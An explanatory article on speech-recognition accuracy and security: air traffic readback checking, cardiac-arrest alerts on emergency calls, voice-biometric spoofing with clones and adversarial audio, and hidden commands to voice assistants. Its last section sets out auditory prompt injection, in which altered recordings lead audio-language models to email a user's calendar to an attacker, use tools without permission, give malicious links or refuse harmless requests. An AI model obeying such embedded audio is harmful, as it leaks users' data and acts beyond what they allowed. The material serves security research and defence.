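Air traffic control has a routine for catching misheard words within seconds. When a controller tells a pilot to change altitude, speed or direction, the pilot must repeat the instruction, and the controller checks this readback and corrects any mistake. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, give the example of a controller who says "descend flight level one hundred" and a pilot who answers "descend flight level one one zero". If nobody notices, the aircraft stops descending about 1,000 feet too high.

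Controllers miss some wrong readbacks. In older studies that Helmke and colleagues cite, they caught 90 per cent on en-route flights, 63 per cent in airport towers and 50 per cent on approach. Few of the errors they miss do harm. Pilots get perhaps 2 per cent of readbacks wrong, but in one European sample communication errors led to only about 2.4 incidents per million instructions.

A speech recogniser can enter the controller's instructions into a display, check each pilot's readback against the instruction, or warn of a dangerous instruction, such as a clearance to use a closed runway. Controllers can tolerate many more errors in the display than false alarms from the other two uses.

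### Wrong words and wrong commands

Pilots often repeat an instruction in different words. A controller might say "contact tower on frequency one one eight decimal seven zero zero" and the pilot might answer "tower one eighteen seven", which is correct. Software that compared the two word for word would flag the answer as an error. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and their partners therefore convert each transcript into commands. A command consists of a callsign (which identifies the aircraft), the type of instruction, a value and any conditions. The software recognises a command only if it gets every part right. Otherwise it produces a wrong command or none at all.

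One wrong word can make a whole callsign or command wrong. *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021) reports a test of a recogniser on radio recordings from the streaming network LiveATC. The recogniser had a word error rate of 28 per cent but got only 41 per cent of callsigns completely right.

Newer systems are much better. Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023) tested one with controllers in a simulator (*Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*). Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues did the same for ground traffic at Frankfurt airport (*Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition*). Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues used real recordings from London and Iceland in HAAWAII, a European project led by DLR (*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*).

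| Speech | WER | Commands recognised | Commands wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, radar simulator | – | 92.5% | 2.4% |
| Controllers, Frankfurt simulator | 3.1% | 91.8% | – |
| Controllers, London | 2.8% | 93.2% | 3.6% |
| Pilots, London | 7.1% | 79.9% | 11.5% |
| Controllers, Iceland | 2.9% | 92.3% | 4.3% |
| Pilots, Iceland | 10.4% | 71.3% | 9.7% |

A perfect transcript would not remove all wrong commands. When the HAAWAII team gave human transcripts to the software, the share of wrong commands fell from 11.5 to 3.1 per cent for London pilots, but only from 4.3 to 4.2 per cent for Icelandic controllers. The Icelandic controllers' remaining errors came from phrases that the software's rules did not cover.

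### Filling in a display

In many systems, controllers must type or click what they have just said so that other software can use it. This can take up to a third of their working time, according to research that Kleinert and colleagues cite. A recogniser that gets 90 per cent of commands right is already useful, because controllers then have to enter only one in ten by hand, as DLRmagazine's *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control* points out.

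This assumes that controllers notice which entries need correcting. In the test by Ahrenhold and colleagues, the software left out about 5 per cent of commands and got 2.4 per cent wrong. A wrong altitude is harder to notice than a blank because it looks like any other entry. Even so, controllers using the software left half as many wrong or missing entries in the display as controllers working by hand. Earlier researchers accepted higher error rates. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance* (2019) describes command error rates of 4.8 to 6.6 per cent as a small amount of false recognitions.

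The Frankfurt system also discards commands that don't fit the traffic, such as an instruction for an aircraft that has just landed to taxi to the runway for take-off. Controllers can undo some other commands with a button. DLR's *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (2023) reports that a safety assessment found the technology adds no safety risks at the controller's desk. DLR develops the technology, so an independent assessment would be stronger evidence.

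A warning that a controller has cleared an aircraft onto a closed runway needs much higher accuracy because such clearances are so rare. If one occurred in every 100,000 clearances, and the recogniser mistook an open runway for the closed one once in 1,000, there would be about 100 false warnings for every real one.

### Checking a readback

Before its tests, the HAAWAII project set a target for its software to detect at least half of all readback errors, with no more than 10 per cent of its alarms being false. The detection target is lenient because the controller is still listening, but the limit on false alarms is strict because controllers start to ignore a system that often interrupts them needlessly.

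Helmke and colleagues calculated how accurate the recogniser would have to be. If pilots get a fraction r of readbacks wrong, the share of alarms that are false is

F = (1 − r) · E / (r · R + (1 − r) · E)

R is the chance that the software recognises both the instruction and the readback correctly, and E is the chance that it gets at least one wrong. The paper took r, the share of exchanges containing a real error, as 2 per cent, R as 78 per cent and E as 2.6 per cent, based partly on the best results then available. In 10,000 exchanges, the software would detect 156 of the 200 real errors but raise about 255 false alarms, so 62 per cent of its alarms would be false. To meet the target of 10 per cent false alarms, E would have to be below about 0.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 0.5 per cent, but according to its own table, more than 20 per cent of alarms would then be false.

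The project later tested its software on 7.7 hours of speech from Icelandic air traffic control. The recordings contained about 2,200 exchanges, 87 of them with a readback error. The software detected 71 of these errors (82 per cent) and raised 145 false alarms, which made up 67 per cent of all alarms. It easily met the project's target for detection but missed the target for false alarms by a wide margin.

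The software appeared to do much better in a staged trial, in which six controllers acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of them with an error. It again detected 82 per cent of the errors, but only 6 of its 48 alarms, or 13 per cent, were false. It raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the correct readbacks, compared with about 7 per cent in the real recordings, but the trial had far fewer correct readbacks that could set off a false alarm.

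Helmke and colleagues compare the software's 82 per cent with the 50 to 63 per cent of errors that human controllers catch in towers and on approach. But the recordings came from en-route control, where the older figure for humans is 90 per cent. The software could still help if it catches errors that people miss.

Controllers would also not want some of the alarms that count as correct. About half of the 87 errors were missing readbacks, and a controller may not care about a small difference in speed. Helmke and colleagues conclude that, before improving the software, someone must decide which errors deserve a controller's attention.

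### Judging how dangerous an error is

Language models might help separate harmless differences from dangerous ones. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a pilot told to turn to heading 330 read back "30" and also got the callsign wrong. One part of the system accepted the readback, but the language model flagged it. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability more systematically, using written text to avoid recognition errors.

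The first task was to extract details such as the callsign and altitude from 500 real transmissions. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India had rated how serious it would be to get each kind of detail wrong, and the team turned the ratings into weights. A callsign or altitude has a weight of 1.0, and a condition such as "after passing RIVER" has 0.5. If a model gets the callsign and condition right but the altitude wrong, an ordinary weighted average gives it 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Chang and colleagues instead use

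score = exp(Σ w_i · ln(ε + m_i) / Σ w_i)

where w_i is the weight, m_i is 1 for a correct detail and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is 0.00001, to avoid the logarithm of zero. The same answer now scores 0.01, so correct details can't make up for the wrong altitude. Missing only the condition gives 0.10.

This score had a correlation of 0.68 with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs, compared with 0.44 for a standard score that treats all details equally. Of the eight models that received only basic instructions, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 did best on the new score with 0.541, although its standard score was 0.737. Part of the gap arises because the new score is a geometric average, which can't be higher than the ordinary average of the same numbers.

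For the second task, the team wrote 1,000 readbacks, including 700 with a deliberate error. The models judged whether each readback was correct and rated its risk on a four-step scale from correct to extreme. The downgrade rate is the share of all readbacks whose risk the model rated too low.

| Model | Instructions or training | Right about whether the readback was correct | Right risk level | Downgrade rate |
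|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Basic instructions | 79.4% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini | Rules and examples added | 80.2% | 54.0% | 4.9% |
| qwen-plus | Basic instructions | 77.8% | 53.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Basic instructions | 70.6% | 24.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned for the task | 94.4% | 93.6% | 8.0% |

With basic instructions, gpt-4o-mini and qwen-plus were about equally good at detecting errors, but gpt-4o-mini underrated the risk nine times as often. It did so 459 times, which amounts to two thirds of the 700 readbacks with errors. It was wrong about whether a readback was correct in only 206 cases, so in at least 253 cases it detected the error but underrated the risk.

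Adding rules and examples to gpt-4o-mini's instructions cut its downgrade rate to 4.9 per cent and hardly changed how many errors it spotted. Much of the problem was therefore probably unclear instructions about what the risk levels meant. A low downgrade rate is not enough on its own, because a model that rated every readback extreme would have a rate of zero, but a controller couldn't use it.

Chang and colleagues warn that their test doesn't predict performance in live traffic, where errors are much rarer. Transcription errors would also make the task harder. In a smaller study by some of the same researchers, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), gpt-4o-mini's risk-weighted score for understanding instructions fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to between 0.04 and 0.07 on transcripts produced by Whisper.

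### Cardiac arrest on emergency calls

Emergency dispatchers also have to find rare cases among many ordinary ones. They should recognise from a call that someone's heart has stopped (cardiac arrest) and tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* examined cardiac arrest calls from 2016 onwards in which nobody had yet started CPR. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 71 per cent of these calls in Copenhagen, 83 per cent in Stockholm and 96 per cent in Oslo.

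Copenhagen's emergency service tried software that uses the words spoken in a call to estimate, every second, the probability of a cardiac arrest. It alerts the dispatcher when the probability passes a threshold. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared the software with dispatchers on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 (about 0.7 per cent) concerned a confirmed arrest.

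| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out (specificity) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Most of the software's alerts were false, despite its specificity of 97.4 per cent, because so few calls concerned an arrest. It wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the nearly 168,000 calls without an arrest, or about 4,370, and correctly flagged about 944 arrests. Only 17.8 per cent of its roughly 5,300 alerts were therefore real, as the table shows. If half of all calls had concerned an arrest, 97 per cent of its alerts would have been correct. For at least half its alerts to be real at the actual rate of arrests, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.6 per cent of the calls without an arrest.

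These false alerts may still be worth accepting. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert in their trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. The increase is much smaller than the number of false alerts because most of those calls had received a full emergency response anyway. By the rule described earlier, following the alerts is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. That seems likely, unless ambulances are so scarce that another patient has to wait.

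### Why the alerts made little difference

In the trial, the software randomly showed or hid its alerts. Among the calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they did not. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.15). Dispatchers were no faster with the alerts, and they gave CPR instructions about equally often, in 64.8 per cent of these calls with alerts and 61.9 per cent without.

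One reason the trial showed no clear benefit is that the software mostly flagged cardiac arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of arrests without visible alerts, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the results puts the effect of the alerts between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The same dispatchers also took calls in both groups, and alerts on some calls may have made them more attentive on others.

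The dispatchers also seem to have paid little attention to the alerts. They recognised an arrest on average 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the software had hidden one. In 22 cases, they never recognised the arrest despite the alert. More than four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers had some reason to trust their own judgement. Blomberg and colleagues suggest more training and fewer false alerts. Reducing false alerts might do more to earn the dispatchers' trust.

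### Who could send a false message?

Ordinary aviation voice radio has no encryption and no check on who is speaking, so anyone within range with a suitable transmitter can talk to pilots and controllers. The readback routine already allows for some confusion about who a message is for. In studies cited by Helmke and colleagues, pilots responded to between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent of transmissions meant for someone else, and people noticed only 39 per cent of these mistakes.

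But a readback checks the content of an instruction, not its source. If an impostor tells a pilot to descend, the pilot can repeat the instruction perfectly. The controller may still notice a readback of an instruction they never gave.

Software that fills in a display could take its audio directly from the controller's microphone, which an outsider can't reach by radio. A readback checker also has to listen to the pilots' channel, where an impostor could set off false alarms until controllers ignored them, though everyone on the frequency would hear the repeated attempts.

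Anyone with a telephone can falsely report a cardiac arrest without technical skill. Copenhagen's dispatchers send an ambulance on suspicion, and 44 per cent of the arrests they suspected turned out not to be arrests. The procedure therefore already accepts many false alarms, although most are presumably honest mistakes. A hidden sound that stopped the software from raising an alert would do little harm while a dispatcher is also listening, but it could be fatal if the software alone decided which calls needed an ambulance.

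## Can a voice serve as proof of identity?

Speech recognition identifies the words someone said, while speaker verification checks who said them. A recogniser should write "fifteen milligrams" whoever is speaking, so it learns to ignore the differences between voices that a verification system depends on. The verification system, in turn, can often ignore the words. A bank's telephone service might use both, but a low word error rate is no evidence that the caller owns the account.

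### From a voice to a decision

A customer first has to enrol. At the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), callers say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times and then answer questions about their tax records, according to the ATO's *Voice authentication* page. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), modern software uses a neural network to turn such recordings into a list of numbers called an embedding, which it stores as the person's voiceprint. The network is trained to give similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and different ones for different people.

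On a later call, the software computes a new embedding v and compares it with the stored one, u. A common comparison score is the cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score s is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the short lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), s is 0.96. The system accepts the caller if s is above the operating threshold.

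The identity checks at enrolment limit how well a voiceprint can prove who someone is. A person who has stolen the answers to someone else's identity questions might be able to enrol their own voice in that person's name.

### Three error rates

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is how often the system rejects the right person, for example because of a cold or a bad line. The false match rate (FMR) is how often it accepts the wrong person. Testers measure the FMR by comparing recordings of one person with the voiceprints of others, and the people recorded aren't trying to imitate anyone. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, warns in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) that such comparisons don't accurately model attacks by real impostors.

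The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of deliberate imitations, such as replayed recordings or synthetic speech, that a system accepts in testing. Testers make the imitations and calculate the rate separately for each kind, so a good result for replayed recordings is no evidence that the system would reject cloned voices.

### What NIST allows

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, SP 800-63B-4, July 2025) sets out NIST's rules for people who log in to American government systems over a network. It doesn't cover national security systems or entry to buildings, and private organisations such as banks can choose whether to follow it.

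| Subject | Rule for biometrics | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups | Required |
| FNMR | Below 5% | Recommended |
| IAPAR | Below 7% | Recommended |
| Consecutive failures before delays begin | At most 5, or 10 with adequate detection of imitations | Required |
| Consecutive failures before the system disables biometrics | At most 50, or 100 with detection of imitations | Required |
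| Second factor | A physical authenticator, such as a security key | Required |
| Comparison of voices | "SHALL NOT be used" | Required |

NIST limits all biometrics partly because the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation. It also notes that biometric characteristics aren't secrets, since anyone can photograph a face. The rules give no separate reason for banning voice while allowing faces and fingerprints. One plausible reason is that a voice system receives only sound, which software can now imitate well.

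The difference between the limits for FMR and IAPAR grows with repeated tries. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, someone who makes no effort has about a 0.05 per cent chance of getting in within five tries, as with the voice-operated door described earlier. For someone whose imitations succeed 7 per cent of the time, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.07)^5 ≈ 30%

A system with adequate detection may allow ten tries before imposing delays, which raises this figure to 52 per cent. NIST doesn't allow voice, so these numbers illustrate biometrics in general. A stolen face or fingerprint is not enough, because the attacker would also need the physical authenticator.

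The figure of 30 per cent assumes that the tries are independent, which they probably aren't. If 7 per cent of users are easy to imitate and the rest are impossible to imitate, repeating the same imitation five times still succeeds against only 7 per cent. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 30 per cent.

Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, show how an attacker with no recording of the victim can exploit a system that reveals its comparison scores. They submitted 50 voice samples, used the scores to estimate the victim's embedding, and had a neural network turn the estimate into speech. Against five research models, this speech passed 62 to 92 per cent of the time at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, which is much looser than NIST's limit. At a stricter threshold, it passed 17 to 60 per cent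 of the time. A slower version of the attack, which kept adjusting the speech after each score, always succeeded and needed about 800 tries on average at the stricter threshold.

NIST's limit of 50 consecutive failures would narrowly stop the faster attack, but its limit of 100 for systems that detect imitations would not. Hiding the scores is a simpler protection. Telephone callers normally learn only whether the system accepted them, but if an app compares voices on the phone itself, someone who controls the phone may be able to read the scores.

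### How well do cloned voices work?

An attacker who has recordings of the victim doesn't need scores. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set the threshold of a speaker verification system so that it accepted one ordinary impostor in 10,000, which is NIST's limit.

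| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |

The system therefore accepted clones at least 4,000 times as often as ordinary impostors. A threshold high enough to exclude most clones would also exclude many real customers, because two recordings of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, and the average clone from Bert-VITS2 falls within that range.

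Hong and colleagues tested a research model that they had trained themselves, although they describe the systems they defeated as commercial. Banks may use better models or additional checks. An attacker could easily find twenty minutes of clear speech from a podcaster, but not from most bank customers. Attackers may soon need much less. *VoxMorph* (2026) blends the voices of two people into one that is meant to match both, using only five seconds of audio. These blends succeeded 67.8 per cent of the time against a verification system with strict thresholds. That rate isn't directly comparable with Hong and colleagues' rate, because matching two people at once is a different task from cloning one.

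There is little public evidence about the products that banks use. Hwang and colleagues asked for official permission to test commercial services but didn't get it. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) describes how a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account in February 2023 with an AI-generated recording of his voice. His success shows that such an attack can work, but not how often it would.

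In the best-known thefts involving cloned voices, the thieves deceived people rather than verification software. In 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated executives, according to Kamel and colleagues. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them got past a voiceprint check.

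### Adversarial audio

An attacker can also start with someone else's voice and add a perturbation that makes the system accept it as the victim's. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this on four research models in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*. When they fed the files directly into the model, white-box attacks succeeded every time. The table shows the results for perturbations built on other models, which had to transfer to the target.

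| Model attacked | Built on one other model | Built on three other models | Built on three, played aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 37–72% | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| X-vector | 23–78% | 88.2% | 75.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 14–57% | 70.3% | 57.8% |
| ResNet | 11–49% | 66.7% | 60.3% |

Targeted attacks transferred much better between speaker-verification systems than they do between speech recognisers, probably because the attacker only has to push one score over a threshold, rather than make the system output every word of a chosen sentence. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker also weakened the attacks less than it does with speech recognisers. When Wang and colleagues used a neural network to simulate the loudspeaker and microphone while searching for the adversarial audio, the success rate against ECAPA-TDNN rose from 57.8 to 75.8 per cent.

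The conditions favoured the attacker. The loudspeaker was 30 centimetres from the phone in a soundproof studio, and the search used the victim's enrolment recording, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. Someone with a good recording of the victim could clone the voice without knowing anything about verification models. Adversarial audio would be more useful against a system that can detect synthetic speech.

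### Do detectors recognise new attacks?

Hong and colleagues trained a detector on speech from their three cloning programs. On new speakers cloned with the same programs, it had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent, meaning that at one threshold it missed 0.83 per cent of the clones and wrongly flagged 0.83 per cent of the real recordings. On speech from eight systems not used in its training, the rate was 24.84 per cent. This second test had only 326 clips, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, but chance can't explain a thirtyfold increase. Background noise raised the rate to 16.24 per cent even for the original three programs, although training on noisy speech cut this to 2.55 per cent. It is harder for developers to prepare a detector for synthesisers that don't exist yet, because they can't train it on examples of that speech.

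A detector can avoid depending on known attacks by learning what genuine speech is like and flagging anything unusual. Wang and colleagues built such a detector for adversarial audio, with an equal error rate of 11.2 per cent. It wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of genuine audiobook recordings and 19.9 per cent of genuine YouTube recordings, which are noisier and more varied. Genuine telephone calls may also cause many false alarms.

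Error rates like these would overwhelm a call centre. Bank of Ireland receives more than 11,000 calls a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Suppose a bank with 11,000 daily calls gets 15 from fraudsters, all using a synthesiser that the detector wasn't trained on. With an error rate of 24.84 per cent, the detector would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag some 2,700 real customers. If it had been trained on that synthesiser, it would wrongly flag about 90.

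### Who still uses voiceprints?

Australian agencies still use voiceprints. The Australian Taxation Office's *Privacy notice* (2026), published on 23 January, still covers callers who enrol or verify a voiceprint. At Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, callers can use a voiceprint instead of a PIN or answers to security questions, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*.

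Complaints to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service show a little of how banks there use voice checks. Halifax treats voice recognition as one of several ways to verify customers and uses others for people it doesn't suit, according to the decision *DRN 6253088*. In *DRN 5929733*, a customer complained that first direct's Voice ID worked badly with regional accents. The ombudsman found no evidence for this and accepted the bank's confidential explanation, but the published reasoning on this point cites no error rates for different accents.

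These cases can't show how many institutions restricted or dropped voice checks in 2025 and 2026, because a bank that stops using them may not announce it. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI had "defeated" voice checks and urged banks to take the threat seriously, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. The experiments with clones support his claim for banks that rely on voice alone.

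### A voice as one signal among several

The best argument for keeping voice checks is that security questions may be worse. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center says in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that criminals can readily obtain the personal data behind many of these questions. A fraudster with a stolen list of 10,000 customers can answer such questions for all of them, but needs a recording of each person to clone their voices. Finextra's *HSBC's Voice ID prevents £249 million of attempted fraud* reports the bank's claim that Voice ID cut telephone banking fraud by more than half in a year and prevented almost £249 million in theft. These are HSBC's own estimates, and they don't show how well the system performs against today's clones.

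Voice checks also shortened the average enquiry to the ATO by 48 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Australian tax office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. At 11,000 calls a day, that would save almost 150 hours of staff time daily.

How much a match proves depends on whether fraudsters use voice clones. Suppose a system accepts 95 per cent of real customers and one ordinary impostor in 10,000. A real customer is then 9,500 times as likely to match as a fraudster who speaks normally. If the system accepts clones as often as in the tests by Hong and colleagues, a real customer is only 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely to match as a fraudster with a clone. Suppose also that one caller in 750 is a fraudster. If no fraudster uses a clone, about one in seven million callers who match is a fraudster. If they all do, the share is between one in 1,650 and one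 in 860.

If only one fraudster in ten uses a clone, the voice check still stops more than nine in ten. That is a good reason to keep the check for now, but its benefit will shrink as cloning gets cheaper and more fraudsters use it. A bank can limit the damage by treating a voice match as extra evidence rather than a replacement for any other check. For example, it could accept a matching voice for a question about opening hours or a recent bill, but require confirmation on the customer's registered phone before sending money to a new account.

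## What is at risk when voice assistants can act?

A voice assistant, like a bank, needs to demand more proof for some requests than for others, because the harm of a misheard command depends mostly on what the software is allowed to do next. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about attacks, but it applies to accidental errors too.

Suppose one recogniser serves four functions, and for each function its owner decides how many ignored commands would be as bad as one wrong action. The cost rule described earlier then gives a different threshold for each one. The ratios here are invented.

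| Action | Ignored commands as bad as one wrong action | Act only if the probability is above | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, at once |
| Buy something | 20 | 0.952 | Usually, by cancelling or returning it |
| Unlock the front door | 1,000 | 0.999 | Only until someone walks in |
| Send a private file | 10,000 | 0.9999 | No |

Even the strictest of these thresholds may not stop an attacker who plays a clear recording of the command.

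### Commands from the television

The first problems came from broadcasts. In January 2017 a newsreader repeated a child's spoken order for a dollhouse, and some viewers' Alexa devices reportedly tried to order one too. Three months later, Burger King triggered voice assistants on purpose. *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017) describes a 15-second commercial whose closing question to Google's assistant made Google Home speakers read out the Wikipedia page on the Whopper.

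About three hours after the launch, the speakers still lit up when the commercial played but no longer answered, according to IOL's *Burger King ad threatens to renew debate* (2017). They still answered users who asked the same question, so Google had presumably blocked that recording.

Amazon built a more general defence. It can fingerprint an advertisement's audio in advance so that Alexa devices ignore the advertisement. For an unexpected broadcast, its servers look for matching audio from different devices. Fortune (2018) reports Amazon's claim that this stops 80 to 90 per cent of devices from responding. At that rate, 1,000 to 2,000 of every 10,000 devices reached would still respond. The server matching also depends on the attack being large, because a recording played in only one home has no audio from other homes to match.

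Amazon added more protection for door locks. Voice unlocking is off until the owner enables it, and Alexa then asks for a four-digit PIN, according to the lock maker Schlage (2023). Three wrong PINs turn the feature off again, according to Consumer Reports. If PINs were random, a broadcast that tried three different PINs in 10,000 such homes would open about three doors. It would open more if many owners chose a PIN like 1-1-1-1, which Consumer Reports advises against. A spoken PIN also gives no protection against someone who has overheard it.

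### Commands that people can't understand or hear

A person at home may notice a strange voice giving commands to a device and cancel them. Researchers therefore looked for commands that the device would recognise but a person would not.

Carlini and colleagues distorted voice commands by removing features of speech that people use but the recogniser probably doesn't. They only needed to be able to try sounds on the recogniser, without access to its parameters. With background noise 15 dB below the commands, two phones recognised 60 per cent of the distorted commands and 85 per cent of normal ones. People understood 41 per cent of the distorted commands and 81 per cent of the normal ones. The results varied a lot by phrase. Listeners had understood the distorted "OK Google" in only 22 per cent of their transcripts, compared with 94 per cent for the distorted "call 911".

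Researchers with full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser, made commands that sounded like noise. Listeners tried 377 times to transcribe them and captured the meaning once. The recogniser got one such command right in 82 of 100 plays, but that recording took 32 hours to make.

DolphinAttack uses sound too high for people to hear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, exploit the fact that a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. It is roughly

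output = A · s + B · s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. When s contains two tones, squaring it creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 30 and 32 kHz, for example, create one at 2 kHz, which is in the range of speech. The device filters out ultrasound only after the microphone has created the new tone, so the filter comes too late. An attacker can build a whole spoken command out of such differences.

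| Attack | What people nearby hear | Range | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted speech | Garbled words | Up to 3.5 m | Conference room, two phones |
| Noise-like commands | Noise | Tested at 0.5 m | Very quiet room, CMU Sphinx |
| DolphinAttack | Nothing | 2 to 175 cm, depending on the device | Mostly a laboratory with bench equipment |

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported ranges of more than 3 metres for an Android phone and more than 2 metres for an Amazon Echo. In separate tests by Zhang and colleagues, an Echo recognised "open the back door" from up to 165 centimetres away. They counted a success when the recognised text matched the command, so the result doesn't show that a door opened. Noise weakened the attack. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise but only 30 per cent of the time with street noise. A portable version of the attack,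 built around a phone, worked from at most 27 centimetres away.

Both teams also tested defences. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 99.8 per cent of the distorted commands, but only 69 per cent of the noise-like ones, which it had not seen in training. Randomly discarding 8 per cent of each recording's samples cut the share of distorted commands that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly from 42 to 27 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on normal speech by about one percentage point. Neither test used an attacker who knew about the defence.

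Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound, and report that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a detector that relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound and has a reported accuracy of 99 per cent. It is unclear how far manufacturers have adopted either idea. The 2017 attack ranges varied so much between devices that they are a poor guide to current devices.

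### Instructions inside a recording

All these attacks have to get a command to the device's microphone. Attackers have another route with audio-language models, because users give these models recordings to summarise or analyse. In auditory prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in such a recording. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in April 2026 with a method called AudioHijack.

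Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting, and an attacker has altered the recording. The alteration makes the assistant begin its reply by agreeing to email the user's calendar to the attacker. The assistant then continues as though the user had asked for this, and calls the calendar and email tools. The recording doesn't need to contain a spoken instruction, because the attacker has optimised it to produce that reply directly.

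The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the search uses many example requests:

minimise the average over c of L(M(x̂, c), r)

Here x̂ is the altered recording, c is a user's request, M is the model, r is the reply the attacker wants and L is the loss. Chen and colleagues used 100 example requests to build recordings and tested them on 100 others. They also favoured recordings that increased the model's attention to the audio, which is the weight the audio has in the choice of each new word. In tests on one model, recordings built for a single request worked for only 18 to 65 per cent of other requests, while those built for many worked for more than 77 per cent.

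The method hides the change by reshaping the sound to resemble an echo. Chen and colleagues call the result imperceptible, but they didn't test it on listeners. They relied on calculated measures of sound quality and compared each altered recording with an echoing version of the original.

They attacked 13 models that anyone can download and run. The average success rate was between 79 and 96 per cent, depending on the misbehaviour. There were six kinds:

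- claiming that the audio is empty or that the model can't hear it
- refusing a harmless request
- stating something false
- giving the user a malicious link
- adopting a different persona, such as a pirate
- using a tool without permission

Both ends of the 79 to 96 per cent range come from tool misuse, which the team could test on only three of the models. The highest figure is for making the assistant run an unwanted web search, and the lowest is for making it read the calendar and email the contents. The other five kinds of attack succeeded 84 to 94 per cent of the time on average across all 13 models. These averages are a poor measure of harm, since an assistant that talks like a pirate counts as much as one that sends a phishing link.

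The attack succeeded less often when it altered a smaller fraction of the recording. Altering 15 seconds made the smallest model reply that it couldn't hear the audio in 97 per cent of attempts with one-minute recordings, but in 58 per cent with ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recordings raised the rate to 89 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI.

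| Misbehaviour | Azure, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
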